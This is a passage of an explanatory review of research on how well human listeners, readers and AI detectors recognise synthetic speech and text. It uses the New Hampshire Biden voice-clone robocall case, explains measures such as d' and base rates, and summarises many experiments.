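# Human Judges and AI Detectors: How Well They Spot Synthetic Speech and Text, Alone and Together

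## What is synthetic persuasion, and how is success at spotting it measured?

Synthetic persuasion is AI-generated speech or text meant to change what someone believes or does. The content may be true or false, so the term covers both a cloned voice begging a grandparent for money and a machine-written reminder to get a flu shot. People try to recognize such messages by listening or reading, increasingly with the help of a detector, software that scores how likely a recording or text is to be AI-made. Researchers use a handful of statistics, several from the psychology of perception, to describe how well people and detectors perform.

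In one well-documented case, 9,581 automated calls went out to potential voters in New Hampshire on January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that resembled President Biden's asked them to "save your vote for the November election." The details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined the organizer, political consultant Steve Kramer, $6 million. Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance produced the voice with commercial software for $150. Kramer also made the calls appear to come from the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was urging people to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

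### Three separate questions

Someone who receives a call like this can ask whether a machine made it, whether somebody is using it to influence them unfairly, and whether it is true. People often treat these as one question, but in New Hampshire answering one did not settle the others. *What a bunch of malarkey* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) reported that one recipient took the voice for Biden's but still recognized a scam, because the words made no sense to her. Three other voters realized that the caller was not Biden and went on to vote, yet the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) treated them as victims of an unlawful attempt to keep them from voting. The day after the calls, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's press release *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) told voters that voting in the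 primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Voters would have needed that correction just as much if a human impressionist had read the script.

The legal outcomes did not depend on anyone detecting the fake either. The FCC's fine was for the false caller ID. Kramer admitted at his criminal trial that he had commissioned an AI voice, and the jury still acquitted him. His defense instead argued, among other things, that the primary was an unsanctioned straw poll and that the message never named Biden (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500. He told reporters that he would not, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

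Two invented examples show that the questions are separate. Suppose a city health department has a language model write a flu-shot reminder, checks the text and sends it under the department's name. The message is machine-written and true, and most people would see nothing unfair in it. Suppose instead that a campaign volunteer writes a text message that deliberately gives the wrong election date. This message is false and unfair. A perfect detector would correctly label it as human-written, but a reader who trusted the message for that reason could miss the vote.

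A cloned voice that reads out a politician's real statement is a harder case. The voice is synthetic and the words are authentic, but whether the recording is fair depends on other things, such as whether the politician agreed to it and whether the clone sounds angrier than the original. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) similarly do not assume that every deepfake (a synthetic recording or image of a person) is disinformation, because someone may make one to entertain or to show off the technology.

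Experimenters also have to choose what to ask participants, and a score on one question does not apply to another. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five experiments, mostly with speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In three of them, participants judged whether a speech was fabricated and could use what the speaker said as a clue. The fourth used only real speeches, some with the original sound and some with an actor's voice in its place. Participants judged whose voice it was, and the content could not help them because all the words were authentic.

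Even the question of whether a machine produced a message does not always have a yes-or-no answer. A human wrote the words of the New Hampshire call, and the calling company added a last sentence that was not in the cloned voice. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) gave listeners 20 clips, 10 of which mixed genuine speech with synthetic segments, and asked them to mark the suspicious parts rather than judge each clip as a whole.

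### From a score to a verdict

A detector addresses only machine origin. It takes in a recording or a text and returns a score, for example between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for items that look more like AI output. To get a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold and treat everything above it as synthetic. A clip with a score of 0.62 counts as synthetic under a threshold of 0.5 and as genuine under a threshold of 0.8, although neither the clip nor the software has changed. (The score need not be a probability, either. A score of 0.62 does not have to mean a 62% chance that the clip is synthetic.)

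A lower threshold catches more synthetic items but also flags more genuine ones. A claim that a detector "catches 99% of fakes" therefore has little value by itself, since software that flags everything catches 100% of them.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that supplies the measures below, describes human judgment in a similar way. A listener forms an impression of how odd a voice sounds and judges it fake if the oddness passes some threshold, usually an unspoken one. Two listeners may hear the oddness equally well but have different thresholds.

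### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and bias

Accuracy is the share of all items that a judge labels correctly. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that the judge calls synthetic. The false alarm rate is the share of human items that the judge calls synthetic. Many papers instead report "accuracy on real items", which is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

Accuracy can hide large differences between judges. Imagine two people who each hear 100 synthetic clips and 100 genuine ones:

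| Invented judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

Two judges can be equally accurate but make different kinds of errors. Suppose each is right 140 times out of 200. Judge A catches nearly every fake but also flags half of the genuine speakers as fake, while Judge B rarely flags a genuine speaker but misses half of the fakes. The difference would matter to an employer screening job applicants or a bank screening transfers.

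The last two columns separate how well a judge can tell the items apart from how ready the judge is to say "fake." Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime," is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

and response bias is

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The scale stretches toward the ends. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1, which matches the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Rates of 0% or 100% would give infinite values, so researchers adjust them slightly before calculating z.

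For judge A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(50%) is 0, which gives a d' of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. Judge B has the same d' and a c of +0.64. The two judges are equally good at telling fake from real, but A leans toward answering "fake" (negative c) and B leans toward answering "real" (positive c). A judge with the same d' and no leaning would reach about 74% accuracy, a few points higher than either of them.

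A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. For a judge who doesn't favor either answer, a d' of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy and a d' of 2 to about 84%. Erscoi and Kinnunen's 47 listeners had an average d' of 0.43, equivalent to roughly 58% accuracy for such a judge. The formulas assume that impressions of synthetic and genuine items follow bell curves of equal width. This is an approximation, so d' is a good summary rather than an exact property of a person.

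The distinction matters most when someone claims that training works. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), which tested photographs rather than speech or text, participants who received help in spotting fakes identified more of them, and more intensive help raised the figure further. They also mislabeled more of the real photographs, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The help seems mainly to have made people more willing to say "fake," so the hit rate alone would have made it look effective.

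### When synthetic messages are rare

The base rate is the share of items encountered in practice that are synthetic. Hit rates and false alarm rates do not account for it, but it largely determines how much people should trust a flag.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 messages in a hypothetical inbox are synthetic. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 18 of the synthetic messages and 49 of the 980 genuine ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, would be correct.

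Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the general rule, which is an application of Bayes' theorem. With h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the chance that a flagged item really is synthetic is

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

With the numbers above, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27% again. The same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time if half of the messages were synthetic, but less than 2% of the time if only one in a thousand were. If h equals f, the judge is only guessing and the formula reduces to b, so the verdict adds no information.

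A flag in the invented inbox is still informative because it raises the chance that a message is synthetic from 2% to 27%, though the message is still more likely to be genuine. Of the messages without a flag, 99.8% are genuine. Someone who accepts every flag wrongly accuses 49 honest senders. This is overreliance, or following the detector when it is wrong. Dismissing every flag means missing 18 synthetic messages that the detector caught, which is underreliance, or rejecting the detector when it is right. For nine in ten flags to be correct at this base rate, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%.

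Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would label 98% of the 1,000 messages correctly, more than the detector's 94.9%.

### How tests differ from ordinary life

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes a typical test, an online listening game. Each clip has a 50% chance of being genuine. Players can replay it as often as they like, choose "real" or "fake," and then see the correct answer. Most experiments on synthetic media likewise use about half fakes and tell people to look for them. Either design choice can distort the results.

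When half the items are fake, accuracy gives equal weight to catching synthetic items and clearing genuine ones. Judges A and B in the invented inbox would then no longer tie, because A would be right about 51% of the time and B about 89%. The proportion of fakes may also change how people answer. Groh and colleagues tested this by showing 1,006 participants 20 speeches each, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated, without revealing the proportion. They found no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. However, participants who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones, which means they said "fake" less readily. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect so many fakes and hesitate to label them as such. If so, sensitivity measured in the laboratory is a better guide to daily life than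 the hit rate or the false alarm rate. But even the lower proportion tested was one in five, far more than most people are likely to meet.

The choice of fakes also affects measured accuracy. Müller and Choong's game uses a voice generator less often when players find it easy to catch. A generator that players catch 90% of the time comes up about a quarter as often as one they catch 60% of the time. This gives better data on the difficult systems, but the hit rate then describes a harder-than-average mix. The game also tells players whether they were right, which raises accuracy. Players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 scored 71.0%, though some of that gain may reflect who kept playing. People rarely get this feedback outside a game.

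Telling people to look for fakes probably makes the largest difference. Lovato and colleagues had 2,016 people watch two short videos on the pretext of rating communication styles, and revealed only afterward that some might be deepfakes. Participants then guessed with 51% accuracy. In an earlier experiment with clips from the same collection, people who knew to look for fakes were 66% accurate. The comparison is weak evidence because the two studies recruited different people and Lovato's participants judged from memory.

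In another video study, Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions. Among viewers who had no warning, 32.9% of those who saw one deepfake among five clips reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. A third group was warned that at least one clip was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them selected only the deepfake, and 45% selected more than one clip, which means they suspected at least one genuine clip. The experiment used a single, high-quality deepfake of one actor, and a fake that was easier to spot might have given a different result.

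For speech and text, the closest evidence comes from the last of Groh and colleagues' experiments, which asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. Participants voiced suspicion about 13.0% of the synthetic audio clips and 8.6% of the real ones. For transcripts, the figures were 7.3% and 4.8%. The audio rates give a d' of about 0.24 and a c of about +1.25, a strong leaning toward "real." When another group judged audio from the same set of speeches and had to say whether each was a fabrication, they were right about 65% of the time, which would correspond to a d' of nearly 0.8 if they had no leaning toward either answer. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people in the first group may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Some of the 200 saw an obviously manipulated video first. That raised suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 percentage points, while the 7.4-point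 rise for fabricated ones fell just short of statistical significance. An instruction to look for fakes is a much stronger prompt than one manipulated video, so laboratory tests probably overstate both how often people catch synthetic messages in daily life and how often they doubt genuine ones.

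## How well can listeners tell synthetic speech from a real voice?

People who listen carefully for synthetic speech do better than guessing, but they still get about a third of clips wrong. The largest test so far is the online game that Müller and Choong described in May 2026. Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about real recordings and the output of 138 speech systems. They recognized 71.2% of the synthetic clips and 64.1% of the real ones. In a 2021 version of the game, players had recognized 72.9% and 72.7%. (A detector that judged the same clips in 2026 was right 94.5% of the time.)

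Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before but increasingly distrust real speech, though their data only partly support this conclusion. If they are right, the main harm from better voice cloning may be that people stop believing genuine recordings.

### Have listeners only become more suspicious?

Anyone with a web browser can play the game. Players state their age, their computer skills and whether English is their native language, and then judge as many clips as they like. After each clip, they learn the correct answer and the detector's verdict. Players choose to take part, tend to be young, and listen on whatever equipment they have. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) describes the 2021 version, which worked the same way but had 472 players and only 13 speech systems.

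If listeners only become more suspicious, they should flag more real voices but also catch more fakes. The 2021 rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.21 and a bias (c) of about 0. At that sensitivity, players who flagged 35.9% of the real clips, as they did in 2026, would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. The 2026 rates give a d' of about 0.92 and a c of about −0.10, so players were worse at telling the clips apart and also leaned slightly toward "fake." With the lower sensitivity and no bias, they would have recognized about 68% of the real clips. On this estimate, reduced sensitivity accounts for about 5 of the 8.6 percentage points lost on real speech, and suspicion for the rest.

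Müller and Choong do not report these values, which are calculated from the published rates for all players pooled together. The clips also differed between the two years. A fall in d' could mean that the fakes improved, that the newer real recordings sound odder, or that the players hear less well. Better fakes seem the most likely explanation.

The differences between generators in 2026 fit that explanation. Players caught 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a research collection, but only 65.9% of those from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a language model builds text. For commercial services such as ElevenLabs, the figure was 61.3%, or a d' of about 0.65. Müller and Choong point out that the stable average hides this gap, and that the most accessible systems are among the hardest to catch. But newer methods are not always this hard to catch. Players caught 76.8% of the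 fakes from flow-matching systems, a recent type of generator.

If the public had become more suspicious of real speech, other experiments should show it too. Three report the rates needed to check this. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested English and Mandarin speakers with an older speech generator. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used ElevenLabs clones of 220 people. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders. The last two columns below are again calculated from average rates.

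| Study | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, 2026 | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | +0.10 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

Outside the game, listeners show no clear trend toward suspicion. Mai's listeners already leaned toward "fake" in 2023, while listeners in the 2025 study and in Gohsen's 2026 study leaned slightly toward "real." The wording of the task may matter as much as the year. Mai and colleagues suspect that mentioning deepfakes in their briefing made people doubt real clips. In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) deliberately wrote "computer generated" instead of "deepfake,"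 and their 1,212 participants were better at recognizing real speech than synthetic speech. It therefore seems too early to say that people in general have lost trust in real voices, although the game's players quite possibly have.

Even without any such trend, a false alarm rate of about a third is a serious problem when fakes are rare. Suppose that 2% of clips are synthetic and people judge them as the 2026 players did. Out of 1,000 clips, they would catch 14 of the 20 fakes and wrongly flag 352 real recordings, so only about 4% of their "fake" verdicts would be right. People who are not looking for fakes wrongly suspect far fewer real recordings, but at the rates of spontaneous suspicion that Groh and colleagues measured for audio, only about 3% of their suspicions would be correct.

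### Why the results vary so much

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for audio (95% confidence interval 38% to 83%), 52% for text and 55.5% across all media. None of these differs significantly from the 50% that guessing would give.

The audio average doesn't show that listeners are guessing. It comes from only eight results, and its interval is probably so wide because those results disagree. Barrington's 300 listeners, for example, were clearly better than chance on both real and cloned voices. Average accuracy over a set of very different fakes is a poor predictor of how well people will do on any particular one.

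Listeners' accuracy seems to depend on which clips they hear. In Warren's experiment, each participant judged 20 clips from one of three research collections, with the same instructions and no feedback. Average accuracy was 65% for one collection, 71% for another and 81% for the third. Different people judged each collection, but each group had at least 270 people, so the clips probably explain most of the 16-point range.

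Gohsen and colleagues also reviewed 12 earlier listening studies and found that many report accuracy between 60% and 80%. A few results are far lower. In one study, participants recognized a familiar professor's cloned voice only 37% of the time. In another, listeners correctly identified 16% of the clips that mixed real and synthetic speech.

A hit rate below 50% does not by itself show that listeners did worse than guessing. Erscoi and Kinnunen asked listeners to mark the suspicious parts of each clip, and they describe detection of fully synthetic speech as below chance because listeners marked only 8.3% of it. However, the same listeners marked just 3.6% of the speech in authentic clips. Together these rates correspond to a d' of about 0.4, so the listeners could tell the two apart slightly but were very reluctant to mark anything. They also gave fully synthetic clips the lowest quality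 ratings, which is further evidence that they heard a difference.

People cannot tell some fakes from human speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti and colleagues tested voices in phone scam scenarios and measured a d' near zero. Most participants mistook six of the eight AI clips for human speech and several human recordings for AI.

In Mai and colleagues' study, a typical listener's confidence-weighted answers would correctly rank a pair of clips, one synthetic and one real, about 74% of the time. Averaging many listeners' answers about each clip raised this to about 95%. Averaging works when different people make different mistakes, so it would not have helped with the six scam clips, where most people made the same mistake.

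### The clues people listen for

Warren and colleagues asked participants whether anything they heard had affected each decision, and categorized more than 20,000 usable answers. Participants most often mentioned intonation and rhythm (22%). Many also mentioned speaking style, such as accent or word choice (18%), or recording quality (14%), and many others said only that a voice sounded human or robotic. Many participants believed that computers cannot produce a convincing accent. Others took breathing or background laughter as proof of a human speaker. Some were wrong, since speech generators can imitate accents and breathing, and anyone can add background noise.

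Other researchers have tested whether such clues help. Barrington's participants mentioned background noise 79 times, yet the amount of noise had no significant effect on their accuracy. Mai's participants named pauses, tone and intonation both when they correctly accepted real clips and when they wrongly rejected them. Some of Gohsen's participants said the news sounded implausible or AI-written, although the real and cloned voices read the same sentences.

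Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 human voices and removed many of these clues by cutting breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings. The 50 listeners found it difficult to tell the two apart, and the clones could sound as real as the human voices. They did not sound more real, although other researchers have reported that AI-generated faces look more real than human ones. The editing made the test hard but also somewhat artificial, because it left the human recordings unusually clean.

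Listeners' confidence is a weak guide to whether they are right. In Gohsen's experiment, confidence barely correlated with accuracy when people only listened (r = 0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and correlated weakly when they also had another task (r = 0.17).

### Recognizing a particular person

A synthetic voice can fool a victim by sounding like a relative, even if it doesn't sound entirely natural, because the victim may never consider whether it is real. Barrington and colleagues separately tested how well listeners judge a speaker's identity and how well they detect synthetic speech.

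In their identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not mention AI. Participants nearly always recognized two real clips of one speaker as a match. When one of the clips was a clone, the typical participant still answered "same" 83% of the time. The typical participant gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of clips from different people with similar voices, so a habit of answering "same" does not explain the result. ElevenLabs made each clone from just two short recordings of the speaker.

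*VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) reports a less alarming result. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures, and when given a clone and a real recording of the same person, they judged them to be different people in 41% of responses. The two studies used different speakers and clips, and the *VIPBench* listeners may already have known some of the voices, so it is hard to say which figure better describes a call from a supposed relative. By either figure, a clone often passes for the person it imitates.

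Having a real recording for comparison can help listeners much more accurately identify synthetic speech. Mai and colleagues played some participants a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and asked which was fake. These participants chose correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for people who judged single clips. But someone who receives a suspicious call almost never has a real recording of the same words.

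Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. Mai and colleagues, whose clips lasted no more than 11 seconds, found almost no benefit from length. The advice is sensible, but it is based on recordings, and results may differ in a live conversation with a cloned voice.

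### What a voice adds to the words

In most of these experiments, the words don't help listeners judge whether a voice is real. They can help with political speech, because people have expectations about what a well-known politician would say. Groh and colleagues measured how much the words and the voice each contributed by presenting the same speeches by Trump and Biden in several forms and asking people whether each was fabricated.

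| Form of the speech | Fakes voiced by an actor | Fakes voiced by text-to-speech software |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Participants who read only a transcript were right less than 60% of the time. Hearing the speech raised accuracy by 24 percentage points when an actor had imitated a politician, but by 7 points when software had produced the voice.

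The two columns come from separate experiments, and the difference between them may partly reflect the procedure. Participants who judged the actor's fakes knew that half of the speeches were fabricated and received feedback, while the others had neither advantage. Another experiment avoided this problem by showing each participant both kinds of fake, though it used video. Participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice. By 2023, then, software imitated the two presidents more convincingly than the actor did.

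The content of a speech can also mislead. The real video that participants most often mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama, unaware that his microphone was on, talking with the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev. People don't expect an unguarded private remark from a president.

### Language, distraction and reassurance

Most listening studies use English. Mai and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between their 281 English-language and 248 Mandarin-language participants, who each heard one female speaker of the language. English speakers mentioned breathing more often as a clue, and Mandarin speakers mentioned cadence and fluency.

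Fake voices seem to be harder to detect in a foreign language. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (not the 2021 game study, despite the title), San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) played Spanish and Japanese clips to 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese speakers. The clips came from audiobooks and interviews, and half were fakes made with ElevenLabs. Overall accuracy was 59%. Participants did better in their own language, and recognized real voices more accurately than fake ones. In the 2026 game, however, native English speakers had no significant advantage, perhaps because people who choose to play a game in English tend to know the language well.

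Outside the laboratory, people often do something else while they listen. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge newsreader clips while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with this task and 68% without it, which is not a significant difference. But the distraction was mild, and only 11 of the 30 participants found the clips easier to judge without it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well someone would judge a voice when answering the phone in a panic.

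The same people then heard clips over news footage that never showed the speaker, and their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that the footage may have helped people concentrate. Practice could also explain the rise, because the clips with footage always came last. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in the first round to 68% in the second, though that increase was not statistically significant.

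Erscoi and Kinnunen tested whether reassurance makes people less likely to notice synthetic speech. They told some participants that they were evaluating a promising new technology and others that an attacker was targeting users. They also showed pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips, and labeled a random half of the clips "This originates from a verified source". None of these cues had a significant overall effect on how much synthetic speech people found. Participants spent about half a minute less on labeled clips, which suggests that they took some notice of the label. With only 47 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also told everyone to look for artificial speech, which probably weakened the label's influence.

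### Practice and training

Listeners do not seem to improve just by hearing more clips. Mai's participants were no more accurate at the end of 20 clips than at the beginning, and neither replaying clips nor spending more time made a real difference. Warren and colleagues also saw no improvement over 20 clips. In both studies, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right.

Hearing labeled examples helps listeners a little. Mai and colleagues played five labeled fakes to half of their participants before the test, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by less than 4 percentage points. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labeled "human" or "AI." Their sensitivity to the best clones went from a d' of 0.27 to 0.34, which is not a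 significant improvement, though the training did change their response bias. Their brain activity also began to differ between human and synthetic speech, so their brains may have registered differences they could not yet use in their answers.

Feedback after every answer looks more promising. The gain in the 2026 game came over roughly the first 20 rounds and then leveled off. Only 136 players were left by round 50, however, so part of the gain may reflect who kept playing.

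An experiment with video avoids that problem because the same people completed both rounds. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 clips in which the sound, the picture or both might be fake, and gave the correct answer after each judgment. When the participants judged the same clips again in a new order, their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. They missed fewer fakes, while their false alarm rate stayed about the same, so they had not simply become more willing to call any clip fake.

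The improvement is still surprisingly small, since the participants had already seen the answer to every question. They changed their verdict on 28% of the clips, and some of those changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The study also had no group that saw the clips twice without feedback, and the second round contained no new clips. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from remembering individual videos, which would not help anyone recognize a new fake.

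## How well can readers tell AI-written text from human writing?

Most people do little better than guessing when deciding whether AI wrote a text. Diel and colleagues calculated an average accuracy of 52%, which is typical. Yet Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five readers whose majority vote was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles. AI-written text often contains clues, but most readers rely on the wrong ones. The few who know which clues are useful seem to have learned them by working closely with AI prose.

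### Why most readers are close to chance

The best-known result comes from a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and Stanford communication professor Jeff Hancock. Participants read self-descriptions from the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelance job site Guru.com. They told human and AI text apart with 50–52% accuracy, according to *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, reports that this figure comes from six experiments with 4,600 participants. The language models used in the experiments were much weaker than today's.

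The participants tended to agree about which profiles sounded human, and they often made the same mistakes. They took correct grammar, first-person pronouns, informal language and mentions of family life as signs of a human writer, which misled them. Hancock worries that developers could tune a model to these expectations, so that its text seems more human than human writing.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested how well ordinary readers can tell newer models' writing from a person's. Each of 3,824 native English speakers made one judgment. They read a short story about a social situation, such as a lie or a misunderstanding, and then two correct answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. Half of the participants had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. The last column below is calculated from d', assuming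 that readers did not favor the first or second answer.

| Source of the AI answers | Task | d' | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 75% |
| GPT-4 | Find the human's answer | 1.10 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Find the AI's answer | 0.77 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | Find the human's answer | 0.27 | 55% |

GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones, but they still differed in ways that readers could have used. A statistical model that considered only features such as length, typos and punctuation separated them from human answers with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's answers. Readers made little use of punctuation and typos and continued to give weight to length. That had been a good clue with GPT-4, which wrote longer answers than people did, but GPT-5's answers were no longer than human ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that readers were relying on habits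 they had formed with older models. (Typos may be a good clue in quick answers to an online questionnaire, but a news article or a campaign email contains few of them.)

Professional experience with a type of text does not seem to help readers much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones (a d' of about 0.5). In another, eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows could not tell which personal statements in fellowship applications came from AI.

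*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news. Participants rated the two as about equally human. The conclusion may be right, but this study is weak evidence for it. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which left very few judgments of human writing for comparison. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper says that 1,054 people each judged at least five items, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports only 2,318.

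Readers may find AI-written news harder to recognize when it is accurate than when it is false. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged the origin of AI-written news 58.6% of the time when it was fake, but only 44.6% of the time when it was true. This may be because people take an implausible claim as a sign of machine writing. If so, a truthful message such as the flu-shot reminder would be especially hard to recognize as synthetic. That difficulty would also help someone who builds a source's credibility with accurate AI-written posts before publishing a false one, a risk the study points out.

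### Five unusually accurate readers

Russell and colleagues ran five experiments with 60 nonfiction articles each. Half of the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each one, a language model wrote an article of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The readers did not see the titles. They labeled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They received no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

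The AI articles became harder to identify over the five experiments. GPT-4o wrote the articles for the first experiment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, a model that reasons before it answers. For the fifth, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. They called these articles "humanized."

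| Reader | Hit rate, all experiments | False alarm rate, all experiments | Hit rate, humanized articles | False alarm rate, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The vote missed one o1-pro article and never flagged a human one. Individual readers were less reliable, averaging a hit rate of about 87% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Reader 3 did well until the o1-pro articles, then caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary ones and none of the humanized ones. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Reader 2, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, did worst in the Claude experiment, with a hit rate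 of 80% and a false alarm rate of 30%.

The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial." They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, such as the habit of listing exactly three things. Grammar and punctuation, originality, and quotations each came up in a little under a quarter. One reader noticed that every expert quoted in an article spoke the same way. Another spotted the names AI gives to invented people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

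Four other people in the first experiment had either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, which gives a d' of only about 0.1. They often took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5, close to the accurate readers' 4.39.

Readers this good seem to be uncommon even among people with relevant experience. Russell and colleagues sought the upper limit of human ability, but only one of the first five people they tested met their standard. They then tried ten more who frequently used language models, had experience editing AI text, and had worked as editors or writers. Five passed a short screening test, and four of those correctly judged at least 54 of the 60 articles. The screening test used articles that most of the original readers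 had misjudged, so it may have excluded some good readers.

The researchers used the first experiment to select the readers, so its results overstate the readers' accuracy. But the later experiments used new articles, and the vote was wrong about only 1 of those 240.

The false alarm rate of such a panel is less certain. The panel wrongly flagged none of 150 human-written articles, but a panel that wrongly flags 2% of them on average would have about a 5% chance of the same result. If 2% of all articles were synthetic, only about half of that panel's flags would be correct, compared with about a quarter for one reader with the average rates above.

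### Can readers learn the skill?

Earlier attempts to train people to recognize text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. Immediate feedback looks more promising. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 255 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Each pair contained the real continuation of a text and GPT-4o's continuation of the same text, with texts drawn from a wide range of genres. Participants picked the passage they thought was human-written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn the correct answer after every pair or to see only their overall results at the end.

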